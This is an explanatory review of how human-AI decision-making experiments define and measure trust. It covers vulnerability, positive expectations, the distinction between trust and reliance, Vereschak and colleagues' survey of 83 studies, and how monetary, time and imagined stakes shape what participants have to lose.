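# How experiments measure trust in AI-assisted decisions: vulnerability, expectations, stakes and accuracy

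## What does it mean to trust AI advice?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers a recommendation, prediction or answer and a person makes the final choice. Employers use it in hiring, doctors in choosing treatments, and police in criminal investigations. How well it works depends partly on whether people follow advice that is wrong or ignore advice that is right. Engineers knew about both failures long before current AI. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See described the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See attributed both kinds of failure in part to trust, and researchers have been trying to measure trust in machines ever since.

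Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application, and an AI system recommends approving it. She can accept the recommendation or overrule it. If she approves the loan and the applicant later defaults, the bank loses money and she may have to answer for the decision. If the system wrongly recommends refusal and she follows it, the bank loses a good customer and the applicant loses a loan he deserved. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use credit scoring to show that one piece of advice can expose two people to different risks. The applicant is a decision subject, a person whom an AI-assisted decision affects but who does not operate the system.

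### The usual experiment

Few experimenters study this officer at her bank. According to Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) in *Humans, AI, and Context*, most run lab experiments, usually with participants from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay. A typical study might ask each participant to play the officer, reading a series of applications and deciding on each after seeing the system's advice. To test the hypothesis that explanations increase trust, for instance, the experimenter shows explanations to only some participants, then compares the two groups on a measure of trust, such as a rating from 1 to 7.

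The order of the steps varies between experiments. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that in the most common design, with 46 cases, participants see the advice and then accept or reject it. In 14 cases participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and decided again. This design lets experimenters see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, though real systems rarely work this way. In six cases participants saw advice only if they asked for it, and in three they received some advice at the start and could request more.

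Nobody can observe trust directly, so experimenters choose a concrete procedure, question or recorded behaviour to represent it, a step researchers call operationalisation. One experimenter may ask participants how far they agree that "I can trust the system", an item from one of the questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues reprint in their supplementary materials. Another may count how many recommendations participants followed. Both may then report a finding about trust, although they recorded different things. Researchers also operationalise the supposed causes of trust in different ways. Kim and colleagues found that some had represented a system's "transparency" by showing its internal coefficients, others by giving its overall accuracy, and others by attaching a confidence score to each output. To judge whether a procedure captures trust, one needs a definition of trust.

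### Three definitions

Two of the standard definitions of trust come from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it does not depend on her being able to monitor or control them. Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, looked for what the various disciplines had in common and defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability", based on positive expectations of what the other party intends or does.

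Lee and See extended the idea to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and the agent can be a person or an automated system. Mayer and colleagues, however, had restricted their definition to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Many people would not say that of a credit-scoring program, and philosophers still dispute whether anyone can trust a machine. Researchers on AI advice have mostly accepted the extension and now cite Lee and See more than anyone else.

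McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, compared the three definitions with four others and found that all three include an expectation about a specific party, the prospect of a good outcome, and risk. The three differ over whether trust is an attitude, a willingness or an intention. Lee and See dealt with this by borrowing a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the loan officer may believe that the system has judged similar applicants well. She therefore has a favourable attitude towards its advice, which is trust, so she forms the intention to follow it and clicks "approve". Other factors can intervene at any step, such as a lack of time or her belief that she is a better judge of this particular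 applicant. Lee and See placed trust at the attitude stage because a researcher who equates trust with the click will confuse it with workload, self-confidence and everything else that affects clicking.

Vereschak and colleagues drew three elements of trust from the definitions in their corpus. The first is vulnerability, which means that the person faces an uncertain outcome that could be bad for her. She may know the odds, as when a doctor quotes a success rate, or she may not. The second is positive expectations, which means that she believes the other party will serve her goals and that a bad outcome is unlikely. The third is that trust is an attitude, which may or may not show in what she does.

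### Removing the elements one at a time

Trust requires a person to see that she might be let down and to go ahead anyway. Without that vulnerability, she has only confidence. Vereschak and colleagues imagine a patient with a mild illness whose doctor proposes a treatment that is unlikely to do serious harm. If the patient takes it without considering alternatives and expects only to benefit, that suggests confidence in the doctor. If the treatment could have grave side effects, and the patient looks into the alternatives and still follows the doctor's advice, that suggests trust. Mayer and colleagues took the same distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose example of confidence was leaving the house every morning without a weapon and never thinking of doing otherwise.

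A participant who judges invented loan applications for a flat fee loses nothing if the system is wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that a trust rating from a lab experiment with no incentives or risks measures confidence rather than trust. Jacovi and colleagues add that the person must depend on the advice, since a loan officer who already knows the right answer can't lose anything through the system's error. Jacovi and colleagues applied this test to seven collections of language tasks that researchers use to study AI explanations. They judged that only two or three demanded enough effort, and had serious enough consequences, for trust to be a meaningful question. Their cut-offs were rough (a few minutes of reading counted as real effort), but a participant who can check an answer at a glance has little need to trust it.

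Mayer and colleagues hold that people need trust only in risky situations, but that a person can trust without risking anything. They define trust as the willingness to take a risk, and the risk comes only when the person acts. On their view, the officer can trust the system before she approves any loans, provided she understands what she could lose. They therefore recommended measuring trust by surveying people's willingness to be vulnerable. An experimenter could take this to justify asking about imagined losses. But whether people can say in advance how they would feel with their own money or job at risk has to be tested empirically.

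Trust also requires positive expectations. A patient who takes a treatment but expects no good from it does not trust the doctor, however much is at stake. Predicting the other party's behavior is not enough. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees know exactly what he will do, so they keep quiet. An officer might likewise learn that the system refuses every self-employed applicant, predict its output perfectly, and still think its advice useless. To trust it, she would need to expect it to help her reach her own goals.

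Vereschak and colleagues write that trust can form only when a person thinks bad outcomes are absent or very unlikely, which seems too strict. If she thought them impossible, she would no longer feel vulnerable, and her trust would become confidence. They also mention a treatment with a 30% chance of full recovery, and a patient could surely trust the doctor who recommends it if every alternative is worse. Her positive expectation would then be about the quality of the advice more than the outcome. Mayer and colleagues offer a looser condition, in which a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives and acts if the trust is greater.

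Finally, people can rely on AI advice, in the sense of acting on it, with little or no trust. The patient may follow the doctor's advice because there is no other doctor, or she may trust the doctor but be unable to follow the advice because she can't pay for the treatment. Mayer and colleagues point out that people also cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, if the bank required the officer to write a long justification every time she overruled the system, she might agree with it more to avoid the paperwork than because she trusted it. Rousseau and colleagues describe trust as a condition that can cause such actions or result from them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for cases where the user's trust is close to zero.

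Some recent evidence suggests that trust and reliance can differ. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers asked students to think aloud and then interviewed them about answers from AI systems and human teachers. The students found the teachers more credible but relied on them less because of social barriers, and they relied heavily on AI systems that they trusted less. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it shows how students explain their habits but doesn't firmly measure the gap between trust and reliance. The study also uses "trust" to mean roughly that students considered the teachers knowledgeable, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust in Lee and See's sense.

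Trust and reliance also differ in scale. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that varies from case to case. The officer can have a settled view of the system and still accept its advice on one application and reject it on the next. Terminology also varies in this literature. Some authors call following advice "compliance" and reserve "reliance" for requesting it, while Vereschak and colleagues use "reliance" with both meanings in the same paper. Requesting optional advice is better called advice-seeking.

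### Distrust and perceived trustworthiness

On her first day with the system, the officer may have no view of it. She does not trust it, but it would be odd to say that she distrusts it. Jacovi and colleagues reserve distrust for someone who refuses to be vulnerable because she believes the system may act against her interests, whereas a lack of trust requires no belief. Lee and See use the word for trust that falls short of what the system can do. In their sense, an officer who thinks an excellent system is only fairly good would be distrustful even if she had nothing against it.

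Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, in which case a low trust score is also a high distrust score. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of studies on explainable AI, cites work from 1998 onwards in support of two related but separate dimensions, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) also sees theoretical and empirical grounds for separating them. On that view, the officer can trust and distrust the same system at once. A sceptic could reply that if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, its lowest point is complete unwillingness, and no second scale is needed. The officer might also seem to do both only because they trust the system about salaried applicants and distrust it about the self-employed. Experiments have done little to settle the matter, since only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction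 measure distrust, according to a review cited in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*.

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the other party's qualities. Mayer and colleagues named three qualities, which are ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Because software has no intentions of its own, Lee and See replaced these with performance, process and purpose, where purpose means what the designers intended the system to do. A person can make these judgements without risking anything. Jacovi and colleagues compare an expert who inspects a model's reasoning to a teacher marking a pupil's work. The officer might read an audit, conclude that the system is very competent, and still refuse to base her own decisions on it. So when a participant with nothing at risk rates a system as reliable, the experimenter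 learns what she thinks of the system, but not whether she would expose herself to its mistakes.

### Trust as belief in a contract

Mayer and colleagues argued that the question "Do you trust them?" must specify what the other party is trusted to do, since an excellent analyst may be bad with customers. Jacovi and colleagues included this in their definition of trust through the idea of a contract, which is any behaviour, agreed or assumed, that a person counts on the system to maintain. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of upholding it. A person trusts the model to uphold the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions, which requires her to perceive some risk.

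Being correct is only one possible contract. Jacovi and colleagues list others, drawn from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, such as protecting private data and avoiding unfair bias. The officer could reasonably trust the system to predict defaults but doubt that it treats ethnic groups alike, and a single question about "trust" would not separate these two judgments.

Even a model's correctness involves more than its overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but an officer who knows this pattern may now trust the model on the groups where it is right more often.

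They also call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, so that changing the model's real capability could in principle change the trust, and unwarranted if something else caused it. Suppose the officer trusts the system because its interface looks expensive. Good interfaces and good models may well go together, since both cost money, but if engineers made the predictions worse, her trust would not change.

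Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated". The two ideas are slightly different, because trust is calibrated whenever it matches how well a system performs, and that can happen by luck. If the expensive-looking system happens to be excellent, the officer's trust matches its performance but is still unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

To test whether trust is warranted, an experimenter can measure it, alter the model's real quality, and measure trust again. The experimenter might handicap the model, for instance, or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A large change would be good evidence that participants were responding to quality. If trust doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a participant who has seen only ten applications may not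 notice that the model got worse, even if her trust rests entirely on its record.

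## Which elements of trust do published experiments include?

If trust requires vulnerability and positive expectations, an experiment on trust should include both. Vereschak and colleagues surveyed published experiments to see how many do. Their survey is probably still the most detailed account of how researchers design experiments on trust in AI advice.

The team searched the ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing research. Researchers in this field call their systems anything from an "agent" to a "decision aid", so the team first had to find out which words to search for. An exploratory search found 48 relevant papers and showed which three conferences published such work most often. The team then went through all 8,108 papers in those conferences' proceedings from 2005 to 2020 and found 17 more relevant papers. They adjusted the search terms until the search returned the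 relevant papers they already had.

The final search, in January 2021, returned 5,026 papers. To qualify, a paper had to report results about people's trust in an AI system from a study in which human participants made the final decision. It also had to be a full paper rather than a poster or workshop contribution. Checking formats and abstracts cut the total to 254. The lead researcher read these in full and kept 83. The other 171 were rejected, most of them because they had no human participants or gave participants no decision to make.

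The team interpreted "AI" broadly and included papers on robots, virtual agents and automated vehicles even when they did not mention AI. The 83 papers therefore range from studies in driving simulators to studies of programs that predict the outcome of speed dates. All but four came from conference proceedings, so the results describe research on human-computer interaction much better than research in psychology or medicine.

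### Definitions

Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 described trust as an attitude. Eight of the definitions included something like positive expectations, but only three included vulnerability.

That last figure understates how often papers included vulnerability. One of the three definitions is Lee and See's, which ten of the 22 papers that defined trust adopted, and another is Mayer and colleagues'. Based on the survey's list, more than half of the 22 chose a definition that includes vulnerability. The larger problem is that the other 61 papers did not define trust, so their readers have to guess what it means.

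### Stakes

Vereschak and colleagues looked for vulnerability in the outcomes of the task, on the grounds that participants must feel that their decisions matter. Twelve studies had nothing of the kind. (The survey does not make clear whether this is twelve of all the studies or twelve of the 65 quantitative ones.)

Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real stakes. Twelve of these used money, three made participants wait a few seconds after every wrong decision, and two wasted their mental effort, for instance by letting them work on a long puzzle and then lose. Simulated stakes appeared in 48 studies. In 29 of them the participant faced an imaginary harm, such as a car crash, and in nine somebody else did. Eleven used penalties such as lost game points. The totals for real and simulated stakes add up to more than 65 because a study can use both, for instance by paying for good performance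 and simulating a crash.

More than four fifths of the 65 studies included some vulnerability if simulated stakes count, but fewer than a third did if only real stakes count. The other 45 gave participants nothing real to gain or lose. Of the 12 studies that used money, eight offered only a bonus, so participants could miss out on extra pay but not lose money. In the other four, participants could also lose money.

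Vereschak and colleagues leave open whether a simulated loss can make anyone feel vulnerable. Participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

### Expectations, time and feedback

Few experimenters tried to give participants positive expectations of the system. The survey gives no total, but it cites nine papers in which they did so through instructions or early experience. In two, experimenters told participants how accurate the system was, and in four they described it as reliable or suitably expert. In another group of four, the system's first recommendation or first group of recommendations contained no errors. One of these papers is also among the two that stated the system's accuracy.

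This gap seems less serious than the lack of real stakes, because participants arrive with some opinion of AI and many will expect the system to be useful without being told so. But experimenters who don't try to influence expectations should at least measure them, and only eight of the 55 studies with questionnaires gave participants one before they used the system.

Sessions were short, lasting an hour or less in at least 29 studies, with about 35 minutes of interaction on average. Feedback also came much faster than in most real decisions. Participants in 39 studies learned immediately how they had done, and only six studies delayed feedback. The delay lasted no longer than a block of decisions in four of those six, a day in one, and weeks in the other.

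In the usual experiment, participants can revise their trust after every decision. At work, they may have to wait much longer to find out whether a decision was right. A loan officer may not learn for years that an applicant has defaulted. Baltes, Speith and colleagues point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) that a developer who accepts faulty code from an AI assistant may have left the company before anyone notices the fault. People may therefore learn a system's weaknesses faster in the laboratory than at work, though Vereschak and colleagues found too few studies with delayed feedback to say what difference the delay makes.

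### The guidelines

Vereschak and colleagues drew 16 guidelines from these findings and from the literature on trust between people. They ask researchers to define trust in their papers and to distinguish it from confidence, reliance, distrust and perceived trustworthiness. The definition should then shape the experiment. If it mentions vulnerability, for example, participants need something at stake.

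Real stakes are preferable but often too expensive or unethical. Experimenters can instead simulate a loss and check how immersed participants were, so that readers can judge whether participants behaved as they would outside the laboratory.

The experimenter should also control what participants initially expect of the system, through the instructions or the system's early performance. Vereschak and colleagues make an exception for studies that evaluate a particular system. If a company tells participants that its product is reliable and then asks whether they trust it, their answers will partly reflect what they were told. Much applied research falls under this exception, and in those studies it makes more sense to measure expectations than to set them.

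Other guidelines advise researchers to allow long interactions, recruit larger samples than is usual in human-computer interaction, and ask about participants' experience with the task and with AI. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of designers who want to know whether users trust their college recruitment system. These designers should add stakes, plan how to introduce the system, and consider that a committee may make the real decision and that the students it affects never use the system. Only two of the 83 papers studied groups, and both looked at pairs.

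Each piece of advice is reasonable, but following all of it is expensive because real stakes, large samples and long sessions cost money. Vereschak and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session usually lasts only an hour or two, which makes it hard to study how trust develops. The guidelines are based on theory and on practice in neighbouring fields, and the survey did not test whether experiments that follow them measure trust better.

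### Did the other studies measure something else?

Vereschak and colleagues conclude that several papers investigated confidence, distrust or reliance rather than trust. That conclusion depends on how trust is defined. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines it as "perceived confidence in a system's competence" and lists 29 studies under trust. This definition does not mention risk, so a doctor's rating of a diagnostic program can count as trust even without a patient in the room. It would not count under Lee and See's definition.

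A stricter definition would exclude even more studies. Baltes and colleagues describe a philosophical view that trust is incompatible with monitoring, because someone who checks up on another party can be disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, an experiment that reveals the right answer after every decision would fail to measure trust, even with thousands of dollars at stake, because participants can monitor the system.

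The criticism is most convincing when a paper's measure of trust doesn't match the definition it gives. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) quotes Lee and See's definition, including the part about vulnerability, and then uses participants' estimated or observed accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. A belief about accuracy is at most a positive expectation, so the measure leaves out vulnerability. The 61 papers in the survey that gave no definition can't be inconsistent in this way, but they can fairly be criticized because readers can't tell what their results are about.

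Researchers could avoid the dispute by relabelling their results as "confidence", which would be more honest in many cases. But if participants had nothing to lose, the results still may not carry over to places like hospitals and courts, where mistakes hurt someone. People study trust in AI advice largely because they care about decisions in such places.

The survey recorded the design of each study, which may not match how much risk participants felt. Vereschak and colleagues note that some participants want to get the answers right even when nothing depends on it, and others will ignore a bonus of a few cents. So some people in the 12 studies without stakes may have felt at risk, and some in the 20 with real stakes may not have. Researchers could ask participants how much risk they perceived, but according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, only 11 of 128 highly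 cited articles measured this.

Finally, only one researcher read and annotated the papers. To guard against mistakes, the researcher read them all again two weeks later, in a different order and without looking at the earlier notes. This tests the researcher's consistency, but not whether other readers would agree. The lack of a second reader hardly matters for counting definitions, but it matters more for deciding whether an imaginary car crash makes a participant vulnerable. The survey also contains small errors. It gives the number of quantitative studies as 65 in one place and 66 in another, and it reports the six studies with delayed feedback as 7.6%, although six out of 65 is 9.2%. These problems do not change the broad findings, but a difference of two or three studies is weak evidence.

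### Has practice changed?

The survey's papers all predate ChatGPT, and research on trust in AI has grown a great deal since. Later reviews allow a partial comparison.

There is little sign that studies in general have become more likely to define trust. Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Bach and colleagues in which seven of 23 studies (30%) explicitly defined it, compared with 27% in the 2021 survey. Baltes and colleagues' own results suggest that practice varies by discipline. Of 58 papers from 2022 to 2024 in leading software-engineering venues that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, only three defined it. In information systems, 20 of the 24 research papers they analysed built on an existing theory of trust, as did about half of those in human-computer interaction. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the software-engineering sample includes papers in which trust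 was a side issue, while the other two samples came from the top of Google Scholar's rankings and so probably favour well-known work.

Even highly cited papers may not define trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* covers 1,156 articles published between 2000 and 2023. The most cited is a 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, but did not define trust. Of the 128 highly cited articles that the review covers in detail, 56 applied no theoretical model of trust, and only six derived hypotheses about trust in AI from such a model.

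Of these 128 articles, 108 reported a single study and 88 measured trust only once. The sample favours older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, so it is a poor guide to the newest work. But Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, found similar limits in 96 papers on how to bring trust into line with a system's abilities. None of the studies took place in the field, and few recruited experts, even for specialised tasks such as screening baggage. Novices also took part in 20 of the 22 more recent studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

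Some recent experiments separate trust from behaviour, as the guidelines recommend. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared two ways of explaining alerts about attacks on drones. It measured trust with three parts of a validated questionnaire, and measured reliance separately by recording each operator's decision before and after using the interface. One study can't establish a trend, but it shows that researchers can follow this advice.

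Stakes are the hardest element to follow over time because reviewers have recorded them differently. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) grouped studies from 2018 to 2021 by the kind of decision involved and named risk as one way tasks differ. The tasks range from predicting whether defendants will reoffend to choosing medicines for aliens, where a wrong choice harms nobody. Invented tasks like this suit participants without special knowledge and give the experimenter more control, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to real applications.

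Wischnewski and colleagues judged risk by subject area. They treated security, transport, medicine and the military as inherently high-stakes, and thought that tasks such as classifying plants were less likely to call for trust. This standard applies to the job that the experiment imitates, so a student who looks for weapons in pictures of luggage is doing a high-stakes task even though nobody is endangered if she misses one. Vereschak and colleagues would say that her stakes are simulated at best. A student who earns money for classifying plants correctly has something real at stake, although her task would count as low-risk.

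*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies selected because they involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information. In several of them, the risk existed only in the way the experimenters framed the task. Six studies are too few to estimate how common this is.

No count of vulnerability in trust experiments seems to have appeared since 2021. The figure of 20 studies in 65 describes research up to about 2020, so applying it to current experiments means extrapolating. Real stakes may have become more common since then, but the later reviews did not count them in a way that would show it.

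## How do experiments give participants something to lose?

Experimenters cannot ethically impose most of the losses that make trust matter outside the laboratory, so they use smaller or fictional ones. They pay participants for good decisions, make them wait after bad ones, keep score, or describe a fictional disaster. It helps to compare these methods by how a participant would be worse off at the end of the session if the AI system had failed.

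### Money

The simplest way to give participants something to lose is to offer a bonus. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 139 crowdworkers played geological surveyors and judged soil samples, shown as patterns of blue and orange squares in nearly equal numbers, with help from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. Participants received 4 Canadian dollars for taking part and could earn another 2 by getting more than 70% of their answers right. Following bad advice could therefore lose them the bonus, but not the 4 dollars. Because the bonus depended on the overall score, the stakes also changed during the task, and participants who had already made too many mistakes to reach 70% had nothing left to lose.

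*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) used a bonus whose risk resembled that of the decision it studied. Participants divided a pension among investment products after seeing an AI recommendation. The experimenters drew each product's return at random, with wider swings for more volatile products, and the bonus depended on the result. Someone who followed advice to take more risk therefore faced a less predictable bonus, but could not lose the fixed fee for taking part.

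Other experimenters add a penalty. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowdworkers to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants received $3 for taking part, gained 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. They could lose money they had already earned, but it would have taken 150 wrong answers to use up the $3.

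Penalties were larger relative to pay in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants received a base payment of £0.30 for answering six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the versions with stakes, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Six wrong answers would on paper cost 60 cents, more than the base payment.

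Economists have long paid participants for performance because, as Vereschak and colleagues report, it leads them to choose better and guess less, unless the task is too complicated. But very large bonuses can put people under so much pressure that their motivation suffers.

### Time and effort

When experimenters make participants wait after a wrong decision, a crowdworker on a flat fee loses a little income. At $12 an hour, a five-second wait costs less than two cents, so the irritation probably matters more.

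Participants can also lose time by being cautious. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants searched a simulated town for gunmen with the help of a drone. The drone scanned each building, reported the chance of a threat, and recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a participant who went in without it and met a gunman lost 5 points of health. Participants who trusted the drone could therefore lose time if it was too cautious, or health if it wasn't cautious enough.

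Experimenters can't control a loss of effort as precisely as a loss of money. When participants work on a long puzzle and then lose, as in an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, they lose no money but can't recover the effort they put in. The loss presumably grows during the session, since a failure after half an hour wastes more effort than one after two minutes. It also varies between people in ways the experimenter can't control, because someone who enjoys puzzles may not mind the wasted effort.

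### Points and imagined harm

The health points in the drone game had no value outside it. Losing them lowered a participant's score, and whether that bothered her depended on how much she cared about the game.

Experiments can also ask participants to imagine harm to themselves. In the experiments reported in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), participants went on a simulated reconnaissance mission with a robot. The robot entered each building first, took readings from sensors that might be faulty, and said whether the participant needed protective gear. Participants who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation. The experimenters scripted the robot's mistakes in advance, so survival depended only on which recommendations a participant followed. Participants therefore had good reason to think about the advice, but their actual loss was a failed mission.

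Researchers who simulate driving often seem to doubt that an imaginary crash gives participants enough to lose. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, many of them add payments to make sure participants face at least some risk.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used imagined harm to others as the stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make the decision feel grave, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children.

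Participants said they took the task seriously, and their behaviour partly supports this. Those who had first judged a target to be civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first judged it to be an enemy, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to simulate killing. This suggests that participants entered into the story, but it doesn't show that they felt they had anything to lose themselves. The researchers also didn't compare the drone story with a harmless one, so the results can't show how much the reminder about children added.

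Harm to others can also be real. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) discusses experiments in which some participants play decision subjects, such as loan applicants, and their bonuses depend on what other participants do. A wrong decision then costs somebody money, but the person who makes it has something to lose only if she minds costing a stranger a bonus. Miller considers this ethically less straightforward than an ordinary bonus and insists that these bonuses come on top of everyone's base pay.

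### What the payoffs reward

With money or points, an experimenter can work out in advance what a participant should do to earn the most. Suppose a participant is playing the loan officer. She gains b for each correct decision and loses m for each wrong one. The advice is correct with probability p, and her own judgement is correct with probability q. If she follows the advice, she earns on average

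p × b − (1 − p) × m, which equals p(b + m) − m.

If she decides alone, she earns q(b + m) − m. The difference between the two is (p − q)(b + m), so she should follow the advice whenever p is greater than q. The size of the stakes doesn't change which option is better, even if b and m are multiplied by a thousand. This holds even for someone who dislikes risk, because both options have the same two possible outcomes and the better one makes the good outcome more likely.

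Now suppose she can also abstain and receive nothing, as a real officer might pass a difficult application to a colleague. Following the advice beats abstaining only if p(b + m) − m is greater than zero, or p is greater than m/(b + m). In Marcoccia and colleagues' scheme, where b and m are both 10 cents, this threshold is one half, so a participant should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. With Zhang and colleagues' payments of 5 and 2 cents, it would be two sevenths, or about 29%, so even guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would be better than abstaining. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is never worse than abstaining. An experiment that offers only bonuses therefore gives participants no financial reason to learn when to leave a decision to someone else.

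Attitudes to risk do matter here. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) cites prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than gains. If a participant minds losing 10 cents twice as much as she enjoys winning it, her threshold rises from one half to two thirds. She may then abstain more often than another participant who has the same opinion of the system.

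Finally, she may be able to check the advice before deciding, for instance by reading the whole application. Say that checking raises her accuracy to r but costs her c in time and effort. Compared with following the advice unchecked, it pays when

(b + m)(r − p) > c.

For example, a participant might get advice that is right 80% of the time. Checking it raises her accuracy to 90% but takes effort she values at 10 cents. With a 10-cent bonus for a right decision and a 10-cent penalty for a wrong one, checking gains her an average of 2 cents (0.1 × 20 cents), so it isn't worth the effort. With a bonus and penalty of $1 each, checking gains her 20 cents and is worth it. The table shows her average earnings per decision, assuming she is right 60% of the time on her own.

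| What she does | b = m = $0.10 | b = m = $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Decides alone (60% correct) | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Follows the advice unchecked (80% correct) | $0.06 | $0.60 |
| Checks first (90% correct), less the $0.10 cost | −$0.02 | $0.70 |

Once the bonus and penalty exceed 50 cents each, her best choice changes from following the system unchecked to checking it. She still believes that it is right 80% of the time, but an experimenter who counted unchecked acceptances might report that higher stakes had reduced her trust, when they had only made checking worthwhile. Conversely, a participant who accepts everything unchecked at 10 cents may look complacent, although she is using her time sensibly.

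Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the reward for getting it right. To put a monetary value on that effort, they had participants choose between more money and less work. Participants gave up money for an AI system's help on a harder task, or for a system whose explanations were easier to understand.

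The loss from checking on a robot can be imaginary too. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a robot to feed their cat. They could call home to make sure the cat had eaten, but they would miss a jungle trip if they did.

The calculation treats p, q and r as known, but a participant has to estimate them. Her estimate of p reflects her positive expectations of the system, while b and m represent her vulnerability. If she can only accept or reject the advice, with no option to check or abstain, only her expectations affect what she should do. Raising the payments could still change her behaviour by making her think harder or making her nervous. But if her behaviour stays the same, as the calculation predicts, that doesn't show she was indifferent to the money.

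### How researchers choose and report payments

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI systems. Of these, 83 reported a base payment and 52 a bonus, including 47 that reported both. Eight did not mention payment. (The review lists 41 papers with only base pay, but its other totals imply 36.) The papers cover AI-assisted decisions in general, so we can't tell from these figures whether experiments on trust have begun to use real stakes more often.

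A bonus does not always put anything at risk. Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy, but some rewarded participants for completing an extra survey, which they could do even if the advice was bad. Others involved luck. In one study, the experimenters picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct, so a participant who made 20 predictions would earn an average of 5 cents for each correct one.

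Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. A few cited the minimum wage, a crowdsourcing platform's recommendation or a pilot study. Only a couple of performance-based payment schemes, including Zhang and colleagues' penalty, drew on earlier research. Thirty-six papers gave a purpose for their payments, most often to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discussed how the payments might have affected the results. Only five discussed how the researchers had explained the payments to participants. In one of those five studies, the experimenters promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone.

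Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers design payments in five steps: deciding what the payments are for, setting a fair base rate, designing any bonus, asking participants what they thought of the scheme, and considering how it may have affected the findings. Designing a bonus includes choosing which behaviour to reward and how to convert performance into money. The review also provides a template paragraph for reporting payments, with blanks for details such as the average and median pay, the largest possible bonus and the reason for each amount.

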